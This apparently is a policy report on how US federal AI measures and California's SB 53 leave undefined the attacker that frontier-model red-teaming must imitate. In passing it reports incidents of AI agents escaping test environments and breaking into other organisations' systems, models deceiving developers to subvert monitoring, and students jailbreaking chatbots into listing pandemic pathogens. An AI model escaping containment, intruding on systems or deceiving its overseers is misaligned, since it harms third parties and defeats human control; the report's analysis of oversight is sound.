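The memorandum also assigned testing to government agencies. The institute was to seek voluntary tests of at least two leading models before their release. The National Security Agency was to develop classified tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks, and the Department of Energy was to do the same for nuclear and radiological risks. These instructions identified dangers but left the testers to define the attackers. Classified testers could draw on intelligence about real groups, which is probably the best available basis for specifying an attacker, but outsiders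 would not see which attackers they chose.

### Why a classification is not a requirement

NIST has described attackers in more technical detail in its AI 100-2 series, which classifies attacks on machine-learning systems. The 2025 edition sorts attacks partly by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For generative AI, the goals include making a system unavailable, corrupting its output, extracting private data and getting around restrictions on misuse. Capabilities are mostly what the attacker can control or reach, such as the training data or the model's interface. The attacker may know almost nothing about the model's internals (a "black-box" attack), everything about them (a "white-box" attack) or something in between.

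This classification gives testers a precise vocabulary, but it doesn't tell them which attack to test against. Similarly, a magnitude scale lets engineers describe an earthquake exactly, but a building code must still state which magnitude a hospital has to survive. The classification also doesn't set how demanding a test must be. A company could have one employee type ten prompts and accurately describe the exercise as a black-box test of misuse through the public interface.

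NIST published a draft new edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and four co-authors, 2026) on 9 November 2026. The draft keeps the headings for the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. NIST (2026) says the new edition focuses on AI agents and should give "other standards and future practice guides" a common language. A later standard or law could use that language to set a requirement, for example that a model must withstand a white-box attacker with a stated budget. Comments on the draft close on 18 December 2026.

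The generative AI profile, AI 600-1, is even less specific about attackers. NIST published the final version on the same day as the first draft of AI 800-1 (Akin Gump, *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources*, 2024). The profile accompanies NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risk and covers many problems that need no attacker, such as false answers. It classifies red teams by who takes part, such as members of the public or experts, but does not specify which attackers they should imitate.

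### Guidance since 2025

NIST has continued to work on AI security under the Trump administration. Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a NIST manager expected a cybersecurity profile for AI to appear that summer, along with sets of security controls for different kinds of AI system. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to the AI Safety Institute, has also published *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, which reports how well AI agents withstood attacks by contestants in a public competition. Developers may still choose a different attacker for their own tests.

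The White House completed a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but did not publish it, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported. The framework may specify an attacker, but the public cannot check.

NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, released on 24 November 2026, is the newest document and addresses the subject most directly. "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the administration's term for AI. Comments are due by 22 February 2027. Researchers must decide who the participants will be and how much time they will have before running an uplift study, so NIST now has another chance to recommend a particular attacker.

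## What replaced the federal duty after January 2025?

Voluntary arrangements replaced the federal duty. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day in office, and federal agencies have since tested advanced models by agreement with the companies that build them. In June 2026 he signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary review for models with strong hacking abilities. In September six companies signed a two-page safety accord with him. Neither the order nor the accord describes an attacker that a test must imitate. Members of Congress have proposed binding duties, but the most detailed bill leaves much of the choice of attacker to a regulator and licensed assessors.

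### What the revocation ended

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions" (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The revocation removed the President's instruction to the Commerce Department but didn't by itself cancel what agencies had already done.

Section 5 of Executive Order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025), signed three days later, required three White House advisers to review every policy, regulation and "other action" taken under the old order and identify any that might obstruct the new policy of enhancing American "global AI dominance". Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind the identified actions, or propose to, "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law". If that took time, they had to grant whatever exemptions they could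 in the meantime.

The effects differed for the three things the old order had produced.

The revocation immediately removed the basis for the duty to report. Commerce no longer had an instruction to collect red-team results, and its January 2024 survey was a single request that created no continuing duty. But the revocation did not change the Defense Production Act, which Commerce had used to demand reports. A later president could try to restore the duty if Congress keeps the Act in force.

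The Commerce rule was still a proposal when President Trump revoked Order 14110. Proposed rules aren't binding, so companies did not have to file the quarterly reports it described. Order 14179 doesn't mention the rule, although the review in section 5 was broad enough to cover it. Commerce had been told to remove obstacles to the industry, so it had little reason to finish a rule that the industry considered burdensome.

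NIST's guidance was voluntary, so the revocation did not change anyone's duties under it. The revocation affected the guidance indirectly, because no federal reporting duty relied on it any longer.

Biden's order imposed reporting requirements on developers, but its text did not expressly require any tests. Lawyers and journalists still sometimes describe its revocation as the end of mandatory testing. Linklaters' *New U.S. AI executive order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security*, for example, states that the order had imposed "testing and reporting requirements" on developers. CIO Dive, a trade publication, more accurately describes the lost requirement as one to submit safety tests to the government.

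### Testing by agreement

In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which remains part of NIST. The institute had signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service points out that those agreements didn't provide for public transparency about the testing and didn't include every frontier company.

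NIST announced on 6 May 2026 that CAISI had also signed agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI for "pre-deployment evaluations" of their new models. CIO Dive reported that NIST then took the announcement down without explanation.

A government tester has one clear advantage over a company testing its own model: it can imitate the same attacker against every company's model, so the results are roughly comparable. But a company can decline to sign a testing agreement, and outsiders can't tell from the existence of an agreement whether CAISI imitated a curious amateur or a funded team with permission to retrain the model.

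### Executive Order 14409

The administration became more interested in testing after Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May 2026 that would have allowed the government up to 90 days with such models, but he withdrew it after industry objections. According to The Record's *White House unveils pared-back AI executive order*, AI industry leaders had reportedly pressed for 14 days. The version he signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days.

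The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the full text. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days, until 1 August, to build a system that would work as follows:

1. Agencies develop a classified benchmarking process, meaning a standard set of tests, to assess the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models.
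2. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, determines how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer that wants to know whether its unfinished model qualifies can ask the government.
4. If the model does qualify, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help operators of critical infrastructure strengthen their defences.

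The order counts the 30 days back from the model's release to the trusted partners, although The Record describes them as a period before public release. If a company planned to give its model to banks on 1 June and to the public on 1 July, the government's access could begin on 2 May, two months before the public's.

Every step that involves a developer is voluntary, and section 3(c) bars reading the section as authority for a mandatory licence or permit. The Congressional Research Service identifies three possible gaps: major developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, or the review may be too short to find the risks. It also notes that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, so the government's approach has not always been voluntary.

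Order 14409 sets its threshold by performance in classified tests, whereas Biden's Order 14110 used a public threshold for computing power that developers could check themselves. Test performance is probably a better guide to danger, but a developer may have to ask the government whether its model meets the threshold. The new order is also narrower, because its benchmarks cover only cyber capabilities. They omit biological weapons, which the old reporting clause listed first.

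### The attacker in Order 14409

The order never uses the term "red-teaming". It uses the word "adversaries" once, in a passage about protecting American intellectual property from theft. Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into or damage computers, but neither passage governs the benchmarks.

A cyber benchmark still needs an assumption about who is using the model. Suppose a model reliably finds flaws in banking software but usually fails to turn them into working attacks. A beginner could do little with it, while an experienced criminal might save weeks on every target. The model could fall below the benchmark's threshold when tested alone but well above it when paired with an expert.

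Like the classified tests that the 2024 memorandum ordered, these tests may define the attacker in detail without the public seeing the definition. Agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so some companies may know the tests' assumptions.

The order also does not specify how the government should use its 30 days of access to the model, and it contains no instruction to test the model's safeguards. The Congressional Research Service expects agencies to probe the models for offensive and defensive uses, and warns that participating companies may face closer questioning about their red-teaming results. If so, officials could obtain by request some of the information that Order 14110 had required companies to report.

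On 9 September, advocacy organisations asked the President to publish the voluntary framework, which the White House had completed in August but kept private. Their *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argued that the government's process for reviewing frontier models must be public and that officials should develop it transparently.

### The White House Accord

Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It creates no new regulatory requirements. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

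Under the accord, each company should have four layers of safeguards: internal controls on its models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the rest. The first layer contains nearly everything in the accord about testing. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes that layer at length. Companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether a model behaves as its developer intends) "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". They must also ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems "in unintended ways".

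The three areas identify harms without saying who might cause them, so a company could assume almost any attacker and keep its promise.

The clause on hacking is different because the model itself is the attacker. It followed several incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Mascellino notes that Meta and OpenAI had disclosed testing incidents of their own. Testing for this behaviour doesn't require a human attacker, because the tester gives the model an ordinary task and watches whether it leaves the systems it has permission to use. But the accord doesn't specify what tools the model gets, how long it runs or how closely anyone supervises it, so the tester still has to choose.

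Under the accord, the outside auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. The auditor may therefore not correct a weak choice of attacker. If a company designs a filter to stop beginners who use its public chatbot, an auditor could confirm that it does so without ever considering a chemist who has paid for fine-tuning access. A good auditor might raise the problem anyway, and the accord allows for an "evaluator" as well as an auditor, but its wording doesn't require either to question the design.

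The original text had no deadlines. The administration's AI task force agreed some with the companies at a meeting on 3 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story published in The Jerusalem Post the next day. By 31 December 2026, each company should form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will implement its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have held a board committee meeting on compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

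The January standards are the next obvious place to specify an attacker. The word "internal" suggests that each company will write its own standards, so the six companies may each choose a different attacker. The task force could encourage them to agree on one. It has 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), so its report is due at about the same time as the standards.

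A common choice of attacker could also come from the industry. Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that leaders at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a standards body that would test advanced models before deployment. Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, had proposed one in July, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves. A body that ran the same tests on every member's models would have to decide which attacker the tests should imitate. The same article reports that OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress.

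### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, who had challenged the use of the Defense Production Act in 2024, sponsors the FRONTIER Act. Its text of 22 July 2026 would create an Under Secretary for AI Security in the Commerce Department and several layers of duty (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

The bill would require "large" frontier developers to publish and follow a frontier AI framework. A developer is large if, over three years, it has revenue above $50 million and spends at least $1 billion on AI development. An outside auditor would check each year whether the developer had followed its framework. "Very large" developers, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same period, would also have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the government, which would report at least every six months on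 whether the framework itself was adequate. Breaking the rules on frameworks, audits and reports could cost up to $1 million per violation per day.

The bill's definitions and its sections on rulemaking and transparency contain some parts of a specification, but they do not use the term "red-teaming" or describe a human attacker.

The bill counts help with a weapon as a catastrophic risk only if the model provides "assistance that is not publicly available", and it excludes information that anyone could find elsewhere in a similar form. This implies an attacker who can already read everything public. That assumption fits an expert, who needs only the missing pieces, better than a beginner, who may be unable to use a public paper until somebody explains it. A developer could argue that explaining published work falls outside the definition, even if the explanation helped a beginner more than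 any unpublished information would.

The bill requires a developer to publish a new report when it makes a "substantial modification", and the examples include releasing a model's weights and adding a way to fine-tune it. Both changes give an attacker more access to the model, so the drafters evidently recognised that a safety assessment can go out of date when access changes.

The standard that very large developers must meet also depends on the attacker. A model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how probable and how large each is. Nobody can estimate that probability without assuming who will try. For illustration, suppose that 1,000 beginners each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe with a model's help, and that five funded teams each have a 1 in 100 chance. If all the attempts are independent, the beginners alone produce a risk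 of about 1%:

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^1000 ≈ 1%

Adding the five teams raises it to nearly 6%:

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^1000 × (1 − 0.01)^5 ≈ 5.8%

An assessor who considered only beginners would understate the risk by a factor of almost six.

Under the bill, the Under Secretary would write minimum requirements for frameworks and for assessments, and could fill this gap by specifying attackers in either. Organisations that want a licence would have to submit their proposed tests and methods for approval, so the Under Secretary could reject an applicant that planned to imitate only amateur attackers. Licensed organisations would also have an incentive to be demanding, because they could lose their licence if a model they had verified turned out to lack adequate protection, unless they had reported the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This is a stronger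 check than the accord's, which lets the auditor accept the company's own aims.

### Other federal bills

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would set up a testing programme at the Department of Energy and bar developers who don't take part from deploying the most advanced systems. Government testers would then make many of the choices that Order 14110 left to companies. The department's long experience with nuclear secrets would help it judge what a capable attacker could do.

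According to a Congressional Research Service summary, the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 would cover transparency, assessment frameworks and "security testing of frontier AI models". Security testing normally involves an attacker, but the phrase alone doesn't identify one. The summary also lists the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 among bills that would require evaluation before deployment. That bill addresses discrimination, which can occur without an attacker.

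Any bill that Congress has not passed when its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### Federal efforts to override state laws

Congress can override, or "preempt", state laws by passing a federal law, but a president cannot repeal them by executive order. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump signed an order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also called for a legislative proposal to replace those laws with a national standard. The White House published a national policy framework for AI in March 2026.

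These efforts had not displaced California's SB 53 by November 2026, when *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) examined the choices California faced in implementing it. Order 14409 and the accord are also unlikely to displace it, because both are voluntary and a company can follow them while obeying state law.

The FRONTIER Act would let states help enforce the federal rules. A state attorney general could opt in to receive reports of safety incidents and could sue developers for violations. The state would have to notify the federal Attorney General, whose own lawsuit over the same violations would pause the state's. These powers would not let states write stricter rules. If Congress replaced the state laws with a duty that also left the attacker undefined, states might no longer be able to specify one.

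## What does California's SB 53 require?

California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. The law doesn't require them to red-team their models or to assume any particular attacker. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025 as the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. A July 2025 draft would have required developers to describe their testing procedures in detail, but lawmakers removed that requirement after industry groups objected.

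### The ten matters

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives the enacted text. The main duty falls on large frontier developers, which have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliates. Each must write, publish, implement and comply with a frontier AI framework that describes how it "approaches" ten matters:

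1. incorporating national, international and industry standards;
2. defining and assessing the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
3. applying mitigations based on those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and mitigations when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company;
5. using third parties to assess the risks and the effectiveness of the mitigations;
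6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new public report;
7. securing unreleased model weights against unauthorised modification or transfer;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. governing the company internally so that it carries out these processes;
10. managing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

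Capability thresholds and mitigations both depend on who the attacker is assumed to be, but SB 53 only requires developers to describe their approach. A developer can define its threshold as a score on a virology test without explaining whose abilities the score represents.

SB 53's item on standards could eventually lead developers to define an attacker for their red-teaming. NIST's draft guidance on misuse, AI 800-1, recommends that developers write threat profiles and compare their red teams with the attackers described in them. If NIST finished that guidance, California's large developers would arguably have to describe how they approach incorporating it, but their approach could still leave out the threat profiles.

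### What developers must disclose

Whenever a frontier developer releases a new model, or a substantially modified version of an old one, it must publish a transparency report by the day of release. Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, has to include basic facts such as the release date, the supported languages, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large frontier developers must add summaries of four things:

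- the catastrophic risk assessments they carried out under their frameworks;
- the results of those assessments;
- the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved;
- any other steps they took to follow the framework for that model.

Developers can put the required disclosures in a system card, the document that many companies already publish with a new model. The disclosures don't have to include who the testers were, whom they imitated, what access they had or when they stopped testing. In 2024, METR asked the Commerce Department to collect roughly these details. A developer could probably comply by stating that it assessed the model for biological risk, that the result fell below its threshold, and that an outside firm ran some of the tests.

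The developer also decides what counts as a substantial modification. Suppose a company starts selling fine-tuning access to a model it has already released, so that the original safeguard tests no longer cover every attacker who can reach it. The FRONTIER Act would require a new report, but SB 53 doesn't list such changes, and a company's framework could treat this one as minor.

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses, and they are exempt from the state's public records law.

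All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

### A search for the attacker

The enacted text of SB 53 does not use the terms "red team", "adversarial", "attacker", "test" or "testing". It uses "assess" and "evaluation" instead, which cover both red-teaming and questionnaires.

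SB 53 comes closest to describing an attacker in its item on model weights, which refers to theft or tampering by "internal or external parties". The phrase stops developers from ignoring their own staff in a security plan, but it excludes no one and doesn't distinguish an intern from a foreign intelligence service. It also concerns people who steal or tamper with models, not people who misuse them.

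In the findings at the start of the act, the legislature expresses concern about catastrophic risks from "malicious uses and malfunctions", including AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks. Findings explain why lawmakers acted and may help a court interpret the law, but they don't impose duties.

A third phrase comes from the definition of a critical safety incident. A model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring can count as an incident, but not if it does so in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The drafters evidently knew that developers run tests in which the model is the attacker and didn't want to punish them when a test elicits deception, but they did not require anyone to run such tests.

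### The attackers implied by "catastrophic risk"

Nearly everything in the framework refers back to "catastrophic risk", so the definition of that term determines which attackers a developer has to think about. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

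- provides "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The weapons clause implies that someone receives the help. It doesn't specify how skilled that person is, since "expert-level" describes only the help. A beginner would have the most to gain, but a trained chemist who needs advice on virology would also be getting expert-level assistance.

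SB 53 does imply that the attacker already has search engines and libraries but no chatbot. Like the FRONTIER Act, it excludes information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form, but only "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't defend its model by pointing out that a rival's model gives the same answer. An uplift study designed around this exclusion would compare people who have the model with people who have only the ordinary internet.

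The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, warned of "untrained malicious actors" creating biological weapons. It described a classroom exercise at MIT in which students used chatbots to test whether they could help people without specialised training cause a pandemic. Within an hour, the students had got around the safeguards and had a list of four potential pandemic pathogens. For cyberattacks, the analysis mentioned state-backed attackers. The enacted text includes none of these descriptions, so a developer that tested only against experts, or only against beginners, would not contradict it.

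SB 53 does not specify what access an attacker has to the model. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers risks from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model. "Deploy" includes making a model available for others to modify or copy, so someone seeking a weapon might be using a public chatbot, fine-tuning the model as a customer, or running a private copy. The word "storage" suggests that this person might also have stolen the model.

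In the other two clauses, the model itself is the attacker. These clauses apply only when no human is meaningfully supervising the model, but they do not specify which tools it has, how long it runs or what permissions it starts with. A tester would need to decide all three.

The table sets these two attackers against the parts of an attacker specification.

| Part | Person seeking a weapon | Model acting alone |
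|---|---|---|
| Aim | Mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage, with a listed type of weapon | Harm on the same scale, through a cyberattack, a listed crime or loss of control |
| Skill | Not stated | Whatever the model can do |
| Money and time | Not stated | Not stated |
| Knowledge of the system | Not stated | Not stated |
| Access | Anything from a chatbot account to stolen weights | Tools and permissions not stated |
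| The tester stops | Not stated | Not stated |

The words "single incident" further narrow what counts as a catastrophic risk. Suppose a model working alone extorts $20 million from each of 60 companies, causing $1.2 billion in losses. If each extortion is a separate incident, none comes near $1 billion, so the risk isn't catastrophic. The July draft referred to a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", which would probably have let a regulator add the 60 together. Trade groups complained that this wording contradicted itself and vastly expanded the bill, and the enacted version has only "single incident".

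### Cyberattacks directed by a human

Suppose a criminal gang uses a model to break into an electricity company. The gang chooses the target, the model finds a flaw and writes the code, and a gang member checks each step. The damage comes to $2 billion.

This appears to fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk. The clause on expert-level assistance covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The clause on cyberattacks applies only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and here somebody was overseeing it. The model also didn't evade its user's control, since it did what the gang wanted.

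The clause on evading a developer's control describes something the model does, so it would be a stretch for a prosecutor to argue that the model evaded control because the gang must have jailbroken it. If every jailbreak counted, almost any misuse would qualify, and the limits in the other clauses would be pointless.

A harder case is a gang that types one instruction and leaves the model working for a week. The law doesn't define "meaningful", so a regulator could reasonably treat that attack as unsupervised. That would be slightly perverse, because the definition excludes a criminal who carefully supervises every step, even if that criminal is more dangerous than the gang. More attacks will fall within the definition as models become able to work alone for longer.

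The drafting history supports the narrow reading. The July draft listed "Conduct or assist in a cyberattack" among a model's dangerous capabilities, and "assist" clearly covered the gang. The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups objected that existing software could already assist in a cyberattack, so the bill would cover risks that had little to do with advanced AI. By September, lawmakers had removed "assist" and, in the clause on crimes, replaced "limited human intervention" with a requirement that there be no meaningful human oversight.

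A developer could therefore never test whether its model helps human hackers and still follow a framework that addresses every catastrophic risk in the law. Large developers have other reasons to run such tests, including the voluntary federal review under Order 14409.

### How the testing duty disappeared

SB 53 was State Senator Scott Wiener's second attempt to regulate large AI models. His first, SB 1047 in 2024, would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. According to the committee's July analysis, developers would have had to assess before release whether a model could "cause or materially enable" critical harms, keep the results and take reasonable steps to put safeguards in place. The word "enable" would have covered harm done by people using a model. The bill also banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of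 critical harm, and it required outside audits. A new Board of Frontier Models would have issued guidance on preventing unreasonable risks, and could have used that guidance to describe the attackers developers should consider.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones might be as dangerous, and that it did not account for whether a model was used in a risky setting. He wanted rules based on evidence and noted that the federal AI Safety Institute was already developing guidance on national security risks.

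Newsom then commissioned a group of experts, whose final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach in which developers would disclose how they manage risk and outsiders would check. Wiener's new bill included disclosure requirements and, for a time, outside checks.

The July draft did not specify an attacker either, but it would have made it hard for developers to leave one out. It would have required them to publish a safety and security protocol describing "in specific detail" the testing procedures they used to assess catastrophic risks, including risks from misuse. Describing a misuse test in that much detail is difficult without saying who the assumed misuser is. Developers would also have had to disclose the extent to which outsiders could reproduce their assessments, and reproducing a red-team exercise requires knowing the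 testers' skill, access and time.

The committee then added a requirement for annual audits starting in 2030. Auditors would have checked whether a developer had followed its protocol and whether the protocol was clear enough to support meaningful conclusions about the developer's safety practices. A promise of "rigorous testing by experts" might have been too vague to pass the second check.

The text of 5 September, which the legislature passed, no longer contained most of this. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), a page that tracks the bill's versions, shows that in the official summary "describes in specific detail" became "describes how the large frontier developer approaches", and the reference to testing procedures was removed.

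| Subject | Drafts of summer 2025 | Enacted text |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Describes ten or so matters "in specific detail" | Describes how the developer "approaches" ten matters |
| Tests | Procedures for malfunction, misuse and loss of control | No mention of testing |
| Reproducibility | Developer discloses how far outsiders could repeat its assessments | No requirement |
| Outside testers | Developer discloses their access, independence and any constraints on them | Developer summarises the extent of their involvement |
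| Cyberattacks | Model conducts or assists | Model acts without meaningful human oversight |
| Risk from internal use | Developer publishes its assessments | Developer sends confidential summaries to the state |
| Audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |

Lawmakers narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), for a hearing on 11 September. Winshell's *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

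The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, complained that the July draft demanded detailed planning for "every conceivable misuse scenario", many of them unrealistic. This is a fair criticism of a duty to plan for misuse without limits on who the misuser might be. But a short list of attackers in the law would have answered it, because developers would have known which scenarios they could ignore.

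The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies made two arguments against detailed disclosure. They argued that a developer that publishes its exact methods may have to keep using them after it has found better ones. They also argued that publishing detailed cyber protections would weaken security, comparing it to a bank posting online where its cameras are, what protocols its guards follow and how often it empties the vault. The comparison works well for defences, its main target, but less well for the attacker a test assumes. Disclosing that a test assumed a highly capable attacker would tell real attackers little, though disclosing that it assumed only a weak one would reveal a possible weakness.

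Anthropic supported the final bill partly because it relied on disclosure and avoided the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. Requiring companies to test against a specified attacker would probably count as such a mandate, but requiring them to disclose which attacker they chose would not. The enacted law does not require either.

### What the Attorney General can enforce

Only the California Attorney General can sue for civil penalties under the law's frontier AI provisions. A large frontier developer can face a penalty if it fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a prohibited misleading statement or breaks its own framework. The amount depends on how serious the violation is and can't exceed $1 million, or 0.2% of the annual revenue threshold for a "large" developer. The penalty clause doesn't mention smaller frontier developers,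 though they also have duties under the law.

If a developer's framework specifies the kind of attacker its testing should simulate, that specification becomes enforceable. For example, the Attorney General can sue a company that promises six weeks of testing by specialists but stops after two.

But the law lets developers weaken their commitments as long as they explain the change publicly. A company that expects to break its framework could first change it to shorten the test to two weeks, then release the model and publish the new framework with a justification within 30 days of the change. Critics will compare the two versions, which may embarrass the company, but it would face no other consequence.

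SB 53 also prohibits a frontier developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. If a company claimed that its model withstands "sophisticated attackers" after ten students tried to jailbreak it over a weekend, the Attorney General could call that misleading. The law does not define a sophisticated attacker, and the company could argue in its defence that the claim was reasonable and made in good faith.

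Redactions also make enforcement harder. Developers can remove material from published documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. An attacker specification could qualify on several of these grounds. For example, if a framework revealed that testers stop after three weeks, attackers would learn that longer attacks had not been tested. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

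A redacted commitment presumably still binds the company, but outsiders can't tell when the company breaches it because they can't read it. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General request unredacted records. SB 53 has no equivalent provision, although the Attorney General could probably obtain the unredacted version during a lawsuit.

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, points out that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions.

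Whistleblowers are the most promising of these for red-teaming, because the people who run a test know how long it lasted and whom they were imitating. The law protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which should cover many in-house red-teamers. It doesn't protect contractors. Outside red-teamers and auditors lost their protection when lawmakers removed contractors from the bill, according to the committee's September analysis. This is a significant gap because outside specialists are often the only people with the expertise to imitate a serious attacker.

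State agencies can't use regulations to define the attacker that SB 53 leaves undefined. According to FPF's *California's SB 53*, earlier drafts let the Attorney General make rules on some of the law's definitions, but the final version only has the Department of Technology make recommendations to the legislature. Those recommendations, due each year from 1 January 2027, concern which models and developers the law should cover. They don't have to address what catastrophic risk means or what frameworks must contain. Cities and counties can't define the attacker either, because SB 53 overrides local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

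### The first year

The best-known test of SB 53 came in 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI escaped the environment meant to contain them and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

SB 53 limits which events count as critical safety incidents. Loss of control of a frontier model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts only on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A model's deception of its developer counts without any injury, but only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The bill's July draft also covered loss of control that caused financial or property damage, and it didn't require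 deception to show increased catastrophic risk.

Newsom signed two laws on auditing in September 2026. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, summarises them:

- SB 813 creates a voluntary system in which the state approves independent verification organisations to assess AI models. If someone later sues a developer over harm from a model, an assessment is relevant to the developer's liability but doesn't settle it.
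- AB 1405 requires anyone who audits AI systems to join a state registry from 2029 and to meet standards on independence and reporting.

Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor. Both are mainly about who may do the checking, and an independent auditor can still run tests that imitate a weak attacker. The state could address this through SB 813, which requires it to publish its criteria for approving verification organisations by 1 May 2027. It could refuse to approve an organisation that doesn't state whom its testers imitate.

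On 18 September Newsom went further with *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026). Its preamble describes two kinds of attacker: individuals who had apparently tried to make biological weapons with AI products, and AI agents that had worked alone or together to defeat companies' security protocols. These closely match the two attackers implied by SB 53's definition. But the preamble gives the reasons for the order and doesn't set the terms of any test.

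Moses reports that Newsom ordered agencies to speed up work on the two audit laws and to recommend, by 16 November, policies on mandatory verification, auditors based inside companies, emergency shutdown and wider incident reporting. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) noted that the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years before.

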